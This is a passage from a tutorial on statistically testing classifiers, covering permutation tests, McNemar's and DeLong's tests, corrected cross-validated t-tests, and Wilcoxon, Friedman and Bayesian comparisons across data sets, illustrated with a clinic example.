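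The second test leaves the labels in place. The researcher shuffles each measurement's values independently among the ill patients, then among the healthy ones, and reruns the procedure. This preserves each measurement's distribution within each class, and therefore any information it carries by itself about the disease, but destroys the relations between measurements within a class. The null hypothesis is that there are no such relations, and rejecting it shows that the classifier gains accuracy from them.

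The earlier example of two gene variants shows how the two tests differ. The disease affects exactly those people who carry only one of the variants, so a suitable classifier is always right. Among both the ill and the healthy, half carry variant A and half carry variant B. After shuffling within each class, even the two variants together no longer predict the disease, and accuracy falls to about 50%. Both tests would reject their null hypotheses. If each variant instead raised the risk independently, the first test could still reject its null hypothesis, but the second usually would not.

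A high p-value in the second test means either that the measurements are unrelated within each class or that the classifier does not benefit from their relations. Naive Bayes, for example, is not designed to use such relations. If a complicated algorithm also has a high p-value, a simpler one may predict just as well.

### When shuffling is invalid

Shuffling labels is valid only if, under the null hypothesis, every shuffled arrangement is as likely as the real one. Repeated measurements of the same person usually violate this condition. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are still only 30 independent units for a claim about new people. If each person is either ill or healthy, all of a person's segments share one label, and shuffling the labels of individual segments produces impossible arrangements in which the same person is both ill and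 healthy. The researcher should instead shuffle the labels of whole people and keep each person's segments in the same fold.

Schreiber and Krekelberg measured the effect of this mistake in their simulated scans. Blood flow responds slowly to brain activity, so successive scans look alike and a classifier tends to get several in a row right or wrong. This makes the real scores more variable than scores from individually shuffled scans. Shuffling single scans therefore produced too many false positives, while shuffling whole blocks produced them at the intended 5% rate.

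Shuffling labels across larger units, such as people instead of scans, leaves fewer possible arrangements. With three ill and three healthy people, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.05, however many scans each person provides.

When each person contributes data from every condition, the researcher should shuffle the labels within each person. This preserves the differences between people, which have nothing to do with the conditions. But it does not help if the conditions always come in the same order. Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *How large an effect would we have seen?*, examined a public data set in which participants always imagined speaking words before visualising them. A classifier distinguished the two conditions with 86% accuracy, but time within the session alone separates them perfectly. Randomly shuffled labels have no such link to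 time, so a significant permutation test could reflect either a slow drift in the recordings or a real difference between the conditions.

### Is a classifier the best way to detect a difference?

Many neuroscientists and geneticists train classifiers to find out whether two groups or conditions differ, rather than to make predictions. They take accuracy above chance as evidence of a difference. A two-group test measures the difference more directly, without making predictions. Hotelling's T² test, for example, extends the t-test to several measurements at once. It compares the distance between the group means with the variation within the groups.

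In *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection*, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021) argue that testing whether a classifier's accuracy beats chance wastes statistical power. In their basic simulation, each data set had 40 cases and 23 measurements, all of which differed slightly between the two groups. They calculated every p-value by shuffling labels, so the tests differed only in the quantity they compared. Two-group tests detected the difference more often than accuracy tests did, especially when it was moderate.

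One reason is that accuracy is a coarse measure. It records whether a case falls on the right side of the threshold but not how far from it. It also changes in steps, so with 20 test cases, a test at the 5% level has an actual Type I error rate of 2.1%, because lowering the cutoff by one correct prediction would push the rate above 5%. Hotelling's test had roughly twice the power of a test that used the same information but counted only a linear classifier's right and wrong predictions.

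Cross-validation reduces power further because it trains on one part of the data and tests on another. The settings that give the most accurate predictions also differ from those that give the most power. A support vector machine tuned for accuracy had less power than one with a fixed, stronger penalty.

The earlier blood-test example illustrates the loss. When two groups of ten differ by one standard deviation, a two-sided t-test detects the difference 56% of the time. If a researcher already knew the most accurate rule, which is right 69% of the time, and tested it on 20 new cases, it would pass the one-sided binomial test only about 38% of the time, even though no data were needed to train it.

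Rosenblatt and colleagues found a similar gap in real brain scans from about 200 people, who each heard 20 voices and 20 other sounds. They looked for small regions that responded differently to the two kinds of sound. A two-group test found 1,232 regions and a classifier found 441, with 399 found by both. Nobody knows which regions truly respond differently, but both methods used the same shuffling scheme and control of false findings.

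Earlier comparisons had given conflicting results. Rosenblatt and colleagues report that Olivetti and colleagues (2013) found a slight but inconclusive advantage for logistic regression over a flexible two-group test. Yu and colleagues (2007) preferred a decision tree when the groups differed on only a few measurements, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) preferred a neural network. Rosenblatt and colleagues reply that the neural network did well on large samples with few measurements, where it could learn which features separate the groups. Their own claim covers data with about as many measurements as cases, or more. Even for such data, neither classifiers nor two-group tests were clearly better when the groups differed in a direction in which the measurements vary little.

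A classifier is still the better choice for predicting individual cases. The clinic could not learn from a significant two-group test how many patients its rule would classify correctly, and controlling a computer by brain signals requires a working decoder. For such uses, Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest larger test sets, stronger penalties, and a bootstrap estimate of accuracy in place of k-fold cross-validation. A classifier may also be preferable when data are plentiful and the form of the difference is unknown.

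### What a pass or a failure means

A classifier can beat chance and still be useless in practice. The digit classifier in *MegNIST* had a p-value of about 0.00001, but it was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. That result may encourage researchers to develop the method further, but the classifier is too inaccurate for dialing a telephone number. With 1,000 test cases, even an accuracy of 53% is significantly better than a chance level of 50%.

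Beating chance also doesn't show what the classifier has detected. In their study of imagined speech, Adeika and Osuagwu distinguished imagining a word from resting with about 61% accuracy, and none of 200 shuffles did as well. But the classifier labelled the two seconds before the imagining as "imagining" just as often, because it had detected a change that follows seeing and hearing the prompt. In their other study, a classifier using two electrodes near the lips identified which of four words a person was saying aloud 74% of the time, compared with 42% using 128 scalp electrodes. Most of what a classifier learns from scalp recordings of speech may therefore come from muscles.

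A classifier may fail to beat chance because of its own limits, even when the data contain a usable pattern. According to *Test with permutations the significance of a classification score*, in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, a high p-value can mean either that there is no structure to find or that this classifier could not use it. Adeika and Osuagwu tested for this by adding an artificial signal to real recordings, weakening certain brain rhythms in a pattern that depended on which of four words the person was imagining. At the strongest setting, logistic regression identified the word 98% of the time when trained and tested on the same person. Two versions of a small neural network scored 24% and 29%, where guessing would average 25%. Adeika and Osuagwu recommend that studies reporting a failure also state how large a signal their method could have detected.

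With 20 test cases, even a good classifier often fails the test. A classifier that is right 70% of the time in the long run scores below the 75% threshold in 58% of such tests, while one that only guesses does so in 98%. A failure is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely for the guessing classifier as for the 70% one. A score of 14 out of 20 does not pass, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 88%, so the classifier could be no better than chance or very good.

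## How should two classifiers be compared on one data set?

Suppose the clinic's classifier has done better than chance, and the clinic wants to know whether it is also more accurate than a second one fitted to the same 100 training patients. On the 100 test patients, the first classifier is right 88 times and the second 82 times. If the clinic only has to choose between these two fitted classifiers, the comparison only has to allow for chance in the choice of test patients. Comparing the two learning algorithms requires a different statistical test, because it must also allow for chance in the choice of training patients.

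### McNemar's test for two fitted classifiers

The clinic first counts how often the two classifiers were right about the same patients.

| | Second classifier right | Second classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier right | 79 | 9 | 88 |
| First classifier wrong | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

Patients whom both classifiers got right, or both got wrong, do not help to tell the two apart. McNemar's test uses only the other 12. If the classifiers have the same error rate, each of these 12 patients is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The two-sided p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3:

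p = 2 × Σ_(i = 9 to 12) C(12, i) × (1/2)^12 ≈ 0.15

When the counts are large, researchers usually replace this sum with an approximation. With b and c for the two counts of disagreements, they calculate

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level if the result exceeds 3.84. Here it is 25/12 = 2.08, which also gives a p-value of 0.15. Raschka, in a guide to model evaluation, recommends the exact sum when the counts are small.

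The same two accuracies can lead to a different conclusion if the errors overlap differently. If both classifiers had been right about the same 82 patients and the first had also been right about six more, all the disagreements would favour the first, and the p-value would be 0.03. A simpler test, for the difference of two proportions, gives a p-value of 0.23 in both cases because it ignores this overlap and treats the accuracies as if they came from two separate groups of patients.

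The exact test also requires a minimum lead for significance. If one classifier is right about d more cases than the other, the smallest possible p-value is 2^(1 − d), which occurs when every disagreement favours the leader. With a lead of five cases, the p-value is at least 0.06, so significance at the 0.05 level requires a lead of at least six, whatever the size of the test set. In Varoquaux and Colliot's example, accuracies of 75% and 72% on 100 cases give a lead of only three, so the difference can't be significant.

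Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to three or more classifiers on one test set. In Raschka's example, three classifiers with accuracies of 84%, 92% and 92% on 100 cases give a Q of 7.5 and a p-value of 0.023. This is evidence that the three are not equally accurate, but it does not show which ones differ. Exact McNemar tests of the weakest classifier against the other two give p-values of 0.04 and 0.08. With three pairs to compare, the Bonferroni correction lowers the cut-off to 0.05/3 = 0.017, so neither difference is statistically significant.

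### DeLong's test for two AUCs

McNemar's test needs predictions that are right or wrong, so it depends on the threshold. DeLong's test compares two AUCs on the same patients:

1. For each ill patient, find the share of healthy patients with lower scores under each classifier, and subtract one share from the other.
2. For each healthy patient, find the share of ill patients with higher scores under each classifier, and subtract in the same order.
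3. Average either set of differences. Both averages equal the gap between the AUCs.
4. Divide the gap by its standard error, √(s₁²/m + s₀²/n), where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the differences among the m ill and n healthy patients. In large samples, the result follows a standard normal distribution if the true AUCs are equal.

Suppose the clinic's two classifiers have AUCs of 0.85 and 0.80 on its 10 ill and 90 healthy test patients, with standard deviations of 0.15 among the ill and 0.12 among the healthy. The standard error of the difference in AUC is √(0.00225 + 0.00016) = 0.049, so z is about 1.0 and the p-value is 0.31. The ten ill patients account for 93% of the variance, so testing more healthy people would barely reduce the standard error.

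O'Connell and Speiser criticize DeLong's formula for leaving out the effect of retraining. That criticism does not apply here, because the clinic is comparing two finished classifiers. It would apply if the clinic used the test on cross-validated scores to compare algorithms.

### Pretrained models and small test sets

Many researchers now compare models they did not train. A team that asks two large language models the same questions is comparing fitted classifiers, so McNemar's test suits the models' right and wrong answers. If the team first fine-tunes the models on its own data, it is comparing learning algorithms.

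Test sets are often small. Eve and colleagues list widely used data sets with 510 legal contracts, 974 programming tasks and 1,000 mathematics problems. They also note that the best entries in a public contest on the PatchCamelyon images were statistically indistinguishable.

Suppose two models disagree on 10% of the questions, with one right and the other wrong each time. On 200 questions, the smallest significant result is a 15 to 5 split of the disagreements, a lead of 5 percentage points. On 1,000 questions, it is a 61 to 39 split, a lead of 2.2 points. A true gap of exactly that size would reach significance only about half the time. A team with few questions should report the number of disagreements in each direction as well as the two accuracies. It should also not treat several questions about one document as independent, just as brain researchers should not treat segments from one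 person as separate people.

### Dietterich's comparison of five tests

Dietterich's 1998 paper is mainly about comparing two learning algorithms on a small sample. Its null hypothesis is that the two algorithms have the same average error rate on new cases across random training sets of a given size.

He compared five tests, first in an idealised simulation and then with real algorithms on realistic data. Measuring Type I error requires two algorithms that really are equally good, so he distorted the distance measure of a nearest-neighbour method until the method was only as good as a decision tree.

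| Test | Procedure | Type I error | Power | Runs of each algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of two proportions | One split; treats the error rates as coming from separate test sets | Too high in some situations | Low | 1 |
| McNemar's | One split; uses the disagreements | Low | Slightly below 5×2 cv | 1 |
| Resampled t | Many random splits; t-test on the gaps | Very high | Not pursued | Usually 30 or more |
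| Cross-validated t | Ten folds; t-test on the gaps | Somewhat high | Highest | 10 |
| 5×2 cv | Five rounds of two-fold cross-validation | Acceptable | Slightly above McNemar's | 10 |

Dietterich concludes that researchers should never use the first or third of these tests. The cross-validated t-test detects real differences most often, but produces more false positives than it should. He recommends McNemar's test for algorithms that are too slow to run more than once, and the 5×2 cv test for those that can run ten times.

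When researchers use McNemar's test to compare learning algorithms, it has the same limits as any method that relies on a single split into training and test data. It cannot measure how much the results vary with the choice of training set, and the algorithms' ranking might change with more training data.

### The 5×2 cv test

In each round of the 5×2 cv test, the researcher splits the data in half, trains both algorithms on one half and tests them on the other, then swaps the halves. The two training sets in a round therefore share no cases. Each round i gives two gaps in error rate, a_i and b_i, whose average is m_i. The test uses

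s_i² = (a_i − m_i)² + (b_i − m_i)²

t = a_1 / √[(s_1² + s_2² + s_3² + s_4² + s_5²)/5]

and compares t with a t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. Suppose the gaps in percentage points are 5 and 2 in the first round, then 2 and 3, 3 and 0, 1 and 2, and 3 and 1. The five values of s² are 4.5, 0.5, 4.5, 0.5 and 2, which average 2.4. So t = 5/√2.4 = 3.2, with a p-value of about 0.02.

The numerator is just the first of the ten gaps. If the third round had come first and the researcher had tested its halves in the opposite order, the numerator would have been 0 and the p-value 1. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning*, noticed that the result could depend on factors that should not affect it, and proposed a version that uses all ten gaps:

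F = (sum of the ten squared gaps) / [2 × (s_1² + … + s_5²)]

In the example, F is 66/24 = 2.75, which gives a p-value of 0.14 under an F-distribution with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom. The order of the rounds does not affect this result. In Alpaydin's simulations, the combined test had a lower Type I error and higher power than the original.

The main drawback of both versions is that each algorithm learns from only half the data. For the clinic, that would mean training on ten ill patients instead of the 18 in ten-fold cross-validation.

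### Correcting the t-test for overlapping data

The resampled and cross-validated t-tests both treat the gaps from different splits as independent. Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out how to correct for this. Suppose a researcher makes J random splits, with n₁ cases for training and n₂ for testing, and each split gives a gap d_j with variance V. If any two gaps have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

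Var(average gap) = V × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]

More splits shrink only the second term. The researcher estimates variation from S², the sample variance of the gaps. Since correlated gaps lie closer together than independent ones, S² is too small on average:

E[S²] = V × (1 − ρ)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes V:

Var(average gap) = [1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)] × E[S²]

The ordinary t-test uses only 1/J. The extra term depends on ρ, which cannot be determined from the data. Nadeau and Bengio prove that no general non-negative estimator of this variance built from the test results is unbiased. Bengio and Grandvalet later proved a similar result for k-fold cross-validation.

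They therefore approximate ρ by assuming that the result on a test case depends on that case and not on who was in the training set. Two gaps are then correlated only because their test sets share cases. If v is the variance of a single result, each gap has variance v/n₂. Two random test sets share n₂²/n cases on average, where n = n₁ + n₂, so the covariance of their gaps is (n₂²/n) × v/n₂² = v/n. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives ρ = n₂/n, and ρ/(1 − ρ) becomes n₂/n₁. The corrected statistic is

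t = average gap / √[(1/J + n₂/n₁) × S²]

with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

This explains why Dietterich found the resampled t-test so unreliable. With 30 splits and a third of the data held out each time, n₂/n₁ is 1/2, and the variance of the average gap is 16 times what the ordinary test assumes, which makes the t statistic four times too large. If the approximation holds and the gaps are normally distributed, the test would reject a true null hypothesis about 61% of the time at the 0.05 level.

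For ten-fold cross-validation, n₂/n₁ is 1/9. Suppose the clinic compares two algorithms and finds an average gap of 0.02 in their error rates, with a standard deviation of 0.025 across the folds. This is roughly what would happen if one algorithm made one fewer error than the other in four folds and the same number in the other six. The table gives the results for one run, and for ten repetitions that happen to have the same average and standard deviation.

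| | Gaps | Ordinary t | p-value | Corrected t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 10 | 2.53 | 0.03 | 1.74 | 0.12 |
| The same, repeated ten times | 100 | 8.0 | below one in a billion | 2.3 | 0.02 |

The ordinary t-test treats the 100 gaps as if they came from 2,000 different patients. Its t grows with the square root of the number of repetitions, so enough repetitions would make the difference between almost any two algorithms significant. The corrected t cannot exceed 0.02/(0.025 × √(1/9)) = 2.4, however many times the clinic divides the data again.

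The drop in the corrected p-value from 0.12 to 0.02 is still somewhat suspect, because both rows describe the same 200 patients and a lead of four. Nadeau and Bengio derived the correction for random splits, whose test sets overlap. The test sets in a single ten-fold run do not overlap, so under the same approximation the gaps would be independent and the ordinary test would be right. Applied to one run, the correction is a rule of thumb that allows for overlap between training sets. For very stable algorithms, it makes the variance about twice as large as necessary after one run, but only about 10% too large after ten repetitions. The p-value of 0.12 is therefore probably too high for stable algorithms, while for unstable ones even the corrected test may be too lenient. The clinic should fix the number of repetitions in advance, so that it can't keep repeating until the result is significant.

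The approximation works best for simple models with plenty of data and for methods, such as support vector machines, that change little when a few training cases change. Nadeau and Bengio warn that it suits decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods less well, but the corrected test did well with both in a simulation reported in a shorter version of their paper. They drew 500 samples of 300 cases each from a collection of 20,000 images of letters and tested at the 0.1 level. The ordinary resampled t-test rejected true null hypotheses far too often, while the corrected test rejected them close to 10% of the time. The 5×2 cv test also had an acceptable Type I error but the lowest power, even compared with tests that had discarded 40% of the data to make the comparison fair. Using more than 15 splits added little power.

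They also propose a more cautious test, the conservative Z. The researcher divides the data in half, runs the whole comparison on each half, and uses the squared difference between the two results to estimate the variance. The halves share no cases, so the two results are independent. Smaller training sets usually give more variable results, so the estimate tends to be too high, which keeps false positives down. The test had about the same power as the corrected t-test, but the procedure has to be repeated five to ten times.

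### Would another researcher get the same answer?

Two researchers can apply the same test to the same data and reach different conclusions because they divided the cases differently. Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, say a test has low replicability if its outcome depends strongly on the random division. They argue that researchers should judge tests on replicability as well as on Type I error and power. Two researchers will agree half the time if a test rejects the null hypothesis for half of all possible divisions of a data set, and 82% of the time if it rejects for 90% of them.

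Bouckaert and Frank measured the replicability of several popular tests, using standard algorithms and benchmark data sets. Demšar (2006) reports in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* that they were dissatisfied with the 5×2 cv t-test and chose the corrected resampled t-test. An obvious source of the trouble is that the 5×2 cv t-test's numerator contains only one of the ten gaps. In separate work, Bouckaert advises against sign tests because their replicability is low. These tests count how many gaps favour each algorithm and ignore the size of the gaps.

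Repeating cross-validation makes a test more replicable because it averages out the effect of how the data happen to be divided, but a replicable result can still be wrong. With enough repetitions, the ordinary t-test would give nearly every researcher with the clinic's data the same significant result, even if the two algorithms were equally good and the lead of four patients was a coincidence. The correction is therefore more important than the repetition, and a clinic should use both if it can.

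### Two stable algorithms can make an unstable comparison

Researchers can also compare two algorithms with the interval that Bayle, Janson and colleagues proposed in 2020, applied to the difference in the algorithms' losses on each test case. Three of the four researchers who proposed it have since shown that this difference can lack the stability the interval requires, even when each algorithm is stable on its own.

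Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, measure instability by

r = n × γ / σ²

Here n is the number of training cases, and γ is the average squared change in the loss on a new case from replacing one training case, after subtracting any change in the average loss. The variance of the expected loss across test cases is σ². When comparing two algorithms, "loss" means the difference between their losses. The proof that the 2020 interval is valid requires r to shrink towards zero as the data grow.

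One example is linear regression with the LASSO, which sets many coefficients to zero. For a single LASSO model, σ² approaches a constant because the outcomes are noisy, while γ shrinks faster than 1/n, so r goes to zero and the interval works.

Two LASSO models with penalties of √n and √n + 1 become more alike as n grows. With 10,000 training cases, for example, the penalties are 100 and 101. σ² for the gap between the models shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², but γ shrinks no faster than 1/n^2.5, so r grows at least in proportion to √n. With 100 times as much data, the comparison becomes roughly ten times less stable by this measure.

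The instability comes from variables that have no real effect. The larger penalty moves each nonzero coefficient about 1/n closer to zero but leaves a coefficient of zero unchanged. The estimates for these irrelevant variables tend to be near the point at which the LASSO sets them to zero. Replacing one training case can push such an estimate across that point, which abruptly adds or removes the variable's contribution to the gap. These jumps are rare, but the gap is so small that they make up a growing share of its variation.

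Bayle and colleagues confirmed the failure in simulations with ten variables, six of them irrelevant, using ten-fold cross-validation on 100 to 100,000 cases. The intervals were accurate for a single LASSO model but contained the true gap between two models far less often than they should have, and more data did not help. The same thing happened when an inner round of cross-validation chose the base penalty, as is usual in practice.

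Bayle and colleagues prove this result only for regression with squared error and two nearly identical versions of one method, and they make no claim about other algorithms. In their simulations, ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero, gave stable comparisons. So did soft-thresholding, a close relative of the LASSO, when all ten variables had real effects, but a single irrelevant variable is enough to make its comparisons unstable. The researchers leave open whether an unstable comparison always makes the interval invalid. The theorem covers a very favourable case, with independent, normally distributed variables and a linear relationship, so there is little reason to assume that messier data would be safer.

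If the two rules are almost identical, a clinic loses little by using the slightly worse one. The danger is greater for a researcher who publishes a tiny improvement from tuning as a significant advance. Bayle and colleagues advise checking that a comparison is stable before trusting an interval for it, but they offer no general way to check this.

They do give a fallback that requires only a valid interval for each algorithm. If [L₁, U₁] and [L₂, U₂] are 97.5% intervals for the two errors, then [L₁ − U₂, U₁ − L₂] contains the gap at least 95% of the time in large samples, because each interval misses the true error at most 2.5% of the time. Suppose the clinic's two algorithms have cross-validated error rates of 14% and 12%. With naive intervals for each, the fallback interval for the 2-point gap runs from about −9 to +13 points. It is this wide because it does not account for the algorithms'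 tendency to fail on the same patients, which McNemar's test uses. In one of the LASSO-like simulations, the fallback interval was several orders of magnitude wider than the 2020 interval.

### Finding the better algorithm and proving that it is better

Cross-validation can be good at identifying the better algorithm even when a test on the same data almost never reaches significance. Eve and colleagues compared three neural networks on small samples of the PatchCamelyon images, with 50 repetitions at each sample size. They determined the networks' true ranking using a benchmark of about 245,000 other images. For each repetition, they recorded whether the scores ranked the networks correctly and whether Nadeau and Bengio's corrected t-test found a significant difference in the right direction.

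| Better network, worse network | Training images | True gap in accuracy (points) | Right order, 1 split | Right order, 20 splits | Significant, 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, WideResNet101 | 80 | 6.7 | 70% | 100% | 6% |
| MobileNetV2, DenseNet121 | 240 | 0.9 | 46% | 82% | 0% |
| MobileNetV2, WideResNet101 | 400 | 3.9 | 78% | 100% | 10% |
| DenseNet121, WideResNet101 | 640 | 4.0 | 76% | 100% | 32% |

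In nine of the 14 comparisons with an established difference, the test never reached significance after 20 splits. Bad calibration does not explain this, because the test rejected the null hypothesis in less than 3% of runs on average when Eve and colleagues compared each network with itself.

The power is low because the correction does not shrink with more splits. Each split used a fifth of the sample for testing, so n₂/n₁ is 0.25 and the standard error never falls below half the standard deviation of the gaps. To be significant, the average gap has to exceed about 1.15 standard deviations with 20 splits and about one with unlimited splits. Only a larger sample, which makes the gaps less variable, can increase the power much further.

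More splits kept improving the ranking. Eve and colleagues ran a simulation with three versions of ExtraTrees that used 2, 20 and 200 trees, knowing that more trees were better. Getting the full order right 95% of the time required a sample about a tenth as large with ten splits as with one, and about a ninetieth as large with 100 splits.

If the clinic only has to pick one of two algorithms that cost the same to use, it can reasonably take the one with the better repeated cross-validation score, even with a p-value of 0.12. If it required significance, it would be unable to choose in most of the comparisons above, although the algorithm with the better score was usually the better one. To claim in a medical journal that one algorithm is better than another, the clinic would need stronger evidence, and it would probably have to recruit more patients to get it.

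The ranking can also depend on what "better" means. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 Yelp reviews at a time. XLM-RoBERTa was more accurate on most individual splits, but it sometimes failed to learn and scored very badly, so BERT had the slightly higher average accuracy. A single split put BERT first in only 24% of the 50 runs, compared with 56% for the average of 20 splits. Both methods used the same runs, so McNemar's test can check this difference too. In 21 runs only the 20-split average put BERT first, and in 5 only the single split did, which gives an exact p-value of 0.0025. A company whose software retrains without supervision should care about the average, because it includes the failures. A clinic that trains one classifier and checks it before use could discard a failed run and train again, so it might prefer XLM-RoBERTa.

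## What do results on many data sets show, and do p-values belong there?

The clinic wants the better algorithm for one disease, but a researcher who proposes a new algorithm usually wants to show that it tends to do better on problems nobody has tried yet. The usual evidence is a table of scores for several algorithms on many data sets.

### Why each data set counts as one observation

Demšar set out a widely used way to analyse such tables in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*. Within one data set, results from different splits depend on each other because their training sets overlap. A data set of heart patients and one of mushrooms share no cases, so the differences between two algorithms' scores on different data sets are usually independent. Cross-validation is then needed only to produce a reliable score for each data set. The sample size is the number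 of data sets, often well below 30, however many cases each contains.

The average gap is the simplest summary, but a gap of two points may be large on one problem and trivial on another, and a single extreme data set can dominate the average. Demšar therefore recommends tests based on ranks.

### The Wilcoxon and Friedman tests

For two algorithms, he recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test:

1. Subtract one algorithm's score from the other's on each data set.
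2. Rank the gaps by size, ignoring their signs. The smallest gets rank 1, and equal gaps share their average rank.
3. Add up the ranks of the gaps that favour each algorithm, splitting the ranks of zero gaps evenly.
4. Reject the null hypothesis of equal performance if the smaller sum, T, is at or below the critical value for that number of data sets.

With more than about 25 data sets, researchers can use a normal approximation, in which N is the number of data sets:

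z = [T − N(N + 1)/4] / √[N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/24]

Demšar illustrates the test by comparing an untuned version of C4.5, a decision-tree algorithm, with one that tunes m, the minimum number of cases in a final group. A third version tunes another setting, cf, and a fourth tunes both. The last column of the table lists the AUC ranks of all four versions in that order.

| Data set | AUC, untuned | AUC, m tuned | Gap | Rank of gap | Ranks of the four versions |
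|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sample) | 0.763 | 0.768 | +0.005 | 3.5 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Breast cancer | 0.599 | 0.591 | −0.008 | 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Breast cancer, Wisconsin | 0.954 | 0.971 | +0.017 | 9 | 4, 1, 2, 3 |
| Contraceptive choice | 0.628 | 0.661 | +0.033 | 12 | 4, 1, 3, 2 |
| Ionosphere | 0.882 | 0.888 | +0.006 | 5 | 4, 2, 3, 1 |
| Iris | 0.936 | 0.931 | −0.005 | 3.5 | 1, 2.5, 4, 2.5 |
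| Liver disorders | 0.661 | 0.668 | +0.007 | 6 | 3, 2, 4, 1 |
| Lung cancer | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5, 4, 1 |
| Lymphography | 0.775 | 0.838 | +0.063 | 14 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |
| Primary tumor | 0.940 | 0.962 | +0.022 | 11 | 4, 2.5, 1, 2.5 |
| Rheumatism | 0.619 | 0.666 | +0.047 | 13 | 3, 2, 4, 1 |
| Voting | 0.972 | 0.981 | +0.009 | 8 | 4, 1, 2, 3 |
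| Wine | 0.957 | 0.978 | +0.021 | 10 | 3, 1, 4, 2 |

The ranks add up to 93 in favour of tuning m and 12 against. The critical value for 14 data sets at the 0.05 level is 21, and the smaller sum is below it, so the difference is significant.

Some researchers count only the data sets on which one algorithm is significantly better, which Demšar advises against. If one algorithm beat another on each of 1,000 data sets, but never significantly, the count would be zero, although luck could hardly explain 1,000 wins.

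For three or more algorithms, he recommends the Friedman test. The researcher ranks the k algorithms on each data set, as in the last column, and calculates each algorithm's average rank R_j. Here the averages are 3.14, 2.00, 2.89 and 1.96. The test statistic is

χ² = [12N / (k(k + 1))] × [Σ_j R_j² − k(k + 1)²/4] = 9.28

and a less conservative version is

F = (N − 1)χ² / [N(k − 1) − χ²] = 3.69

This exceeds 2.85, the critical value of the F-distribution with 3 and 39 degrees of freedom, so the four versions are not all equally good. The researcher then needs a follow-up, or post-hoc, test to find out which ones differ. The Nemenyi test compares every pair and requires their average ranks to differ by at least

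q × √[k(k + 1)/(6N)] = 2.569 × 0.488 = 1.25

where q depends on the number of algorithms. The largest difference is only 1.18, so the test finds no significant pair.

A researcher who planned only to compare the tuned versions with the untuned one makes three comparisons instead of six. Holm's procedure sorts their p-values, 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607, and compares them in turn with 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, stopping at the first one that isn't below its threshold. The first two are below theirs, which indicates that tuning m helps, with or without tuning cf.

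### Objections to the tests

Whether two algorithms differ significantly can depend on which others the researcher includes. If the table contained only the untuned version and the one with m tuned, their average ranks would be 1.79 and 1.21. The difference of 0.57 exceeds the critical difference for two algorithms, 0.52. With all four versions in the table, the same pair differs by 1.14, which is less than the critical difference for four, 1.25, although neither version's scores have changed.

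Part of the reason is the deliberate correction for making more comparisons. But the other algorithms also affect the ranks. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, a gap of 0.017 counts as three ranks because the other two versions fall in between, while on lymphography a gap of 0.063 counts as only one. Running a Wilcoxon test on each pair and applying Holm's correction avoids this problem with the ranks.

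A p-value also depends on the number of data sets, just as it depends on the number of patients, so it doesn't show by itself how large a difference is. If one classifier's average lead over another is 0.2 times the standard deviation of their differences across data sets, the t statistic is about 0.6 with ten data sets and 2.0 with 100. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, add that no two classifiers have exactly the same accuracy, so rejecting the null hypothesis of equality only confirms what researchers already knew.

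Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that two algorithms are equally good. *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) makes this point and describes equivalence tests as one remedy. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter.

The p-value can even depend on when the researcher planned to stop. Suppose a new algorithm wins on six data sets and then loses on a seventh. The one-sided p-value from counting wins is 8/128, or 0.06, if the researcher planned to use seven data sets, but 1/64, or 0.02, if the plan was to stop at the first loss.

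Perhaps the deepest objection is that benchmark collections are not random samples. A p-value concerns a population, but it is hard to define one that contains iris flowers, credit applications and chess endgames in known proportions. Researchers mostly use the data sets that are available, and some choices favour their own method. Oh (2026), in *Position*, cites forecasting research by Roque and colleagues in which the choice of data sets alone could make a large share of methods look best.

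### Bayesian tests and practical equivalence

Benavoli and colleagues, including Demšar, want researchers to abandon these tests and instead calculate the probability that one algorithm is better by a margin that matters. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible gap is before the experiment, and updates it with the results to give a posterior distribution. The researcher also sets a region of practical equivalence, a range of gaps too small to matter. Benavoli and colleagues suggest plus or minus one percentage point of accuracy. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelking* (2016) uses the same range and acknowledges that no limits are uniquely correct.

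They compared five algorithms on 54 data sets, with ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation on each. One of them, AODE, relaxes the independence assumption of naive Bayes. On the hepatitis data, AODE led naive Bayes by an average of 0.2 points, with a p-value of 0.048. The posterior lay entirely inside the region of equivalence, so the difference was statistically significant but too small to matter. On a data set about unstored squash, AODE led by 5.6 points, with a p-value of 0.30. The probability of practical equivalence was 9%, and the probability that AODE was better by more than a point was 79%.

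Across all ten pairs of algorithms and 54 data sets, the corrected t-test found 199 significant differences. At a 95% threshold, the Bayesian test classified 142 of them as practically important and six as practically equivalent, and left 51 undecided. It classified 74 of the 341 non-significant results as practically equivalent.

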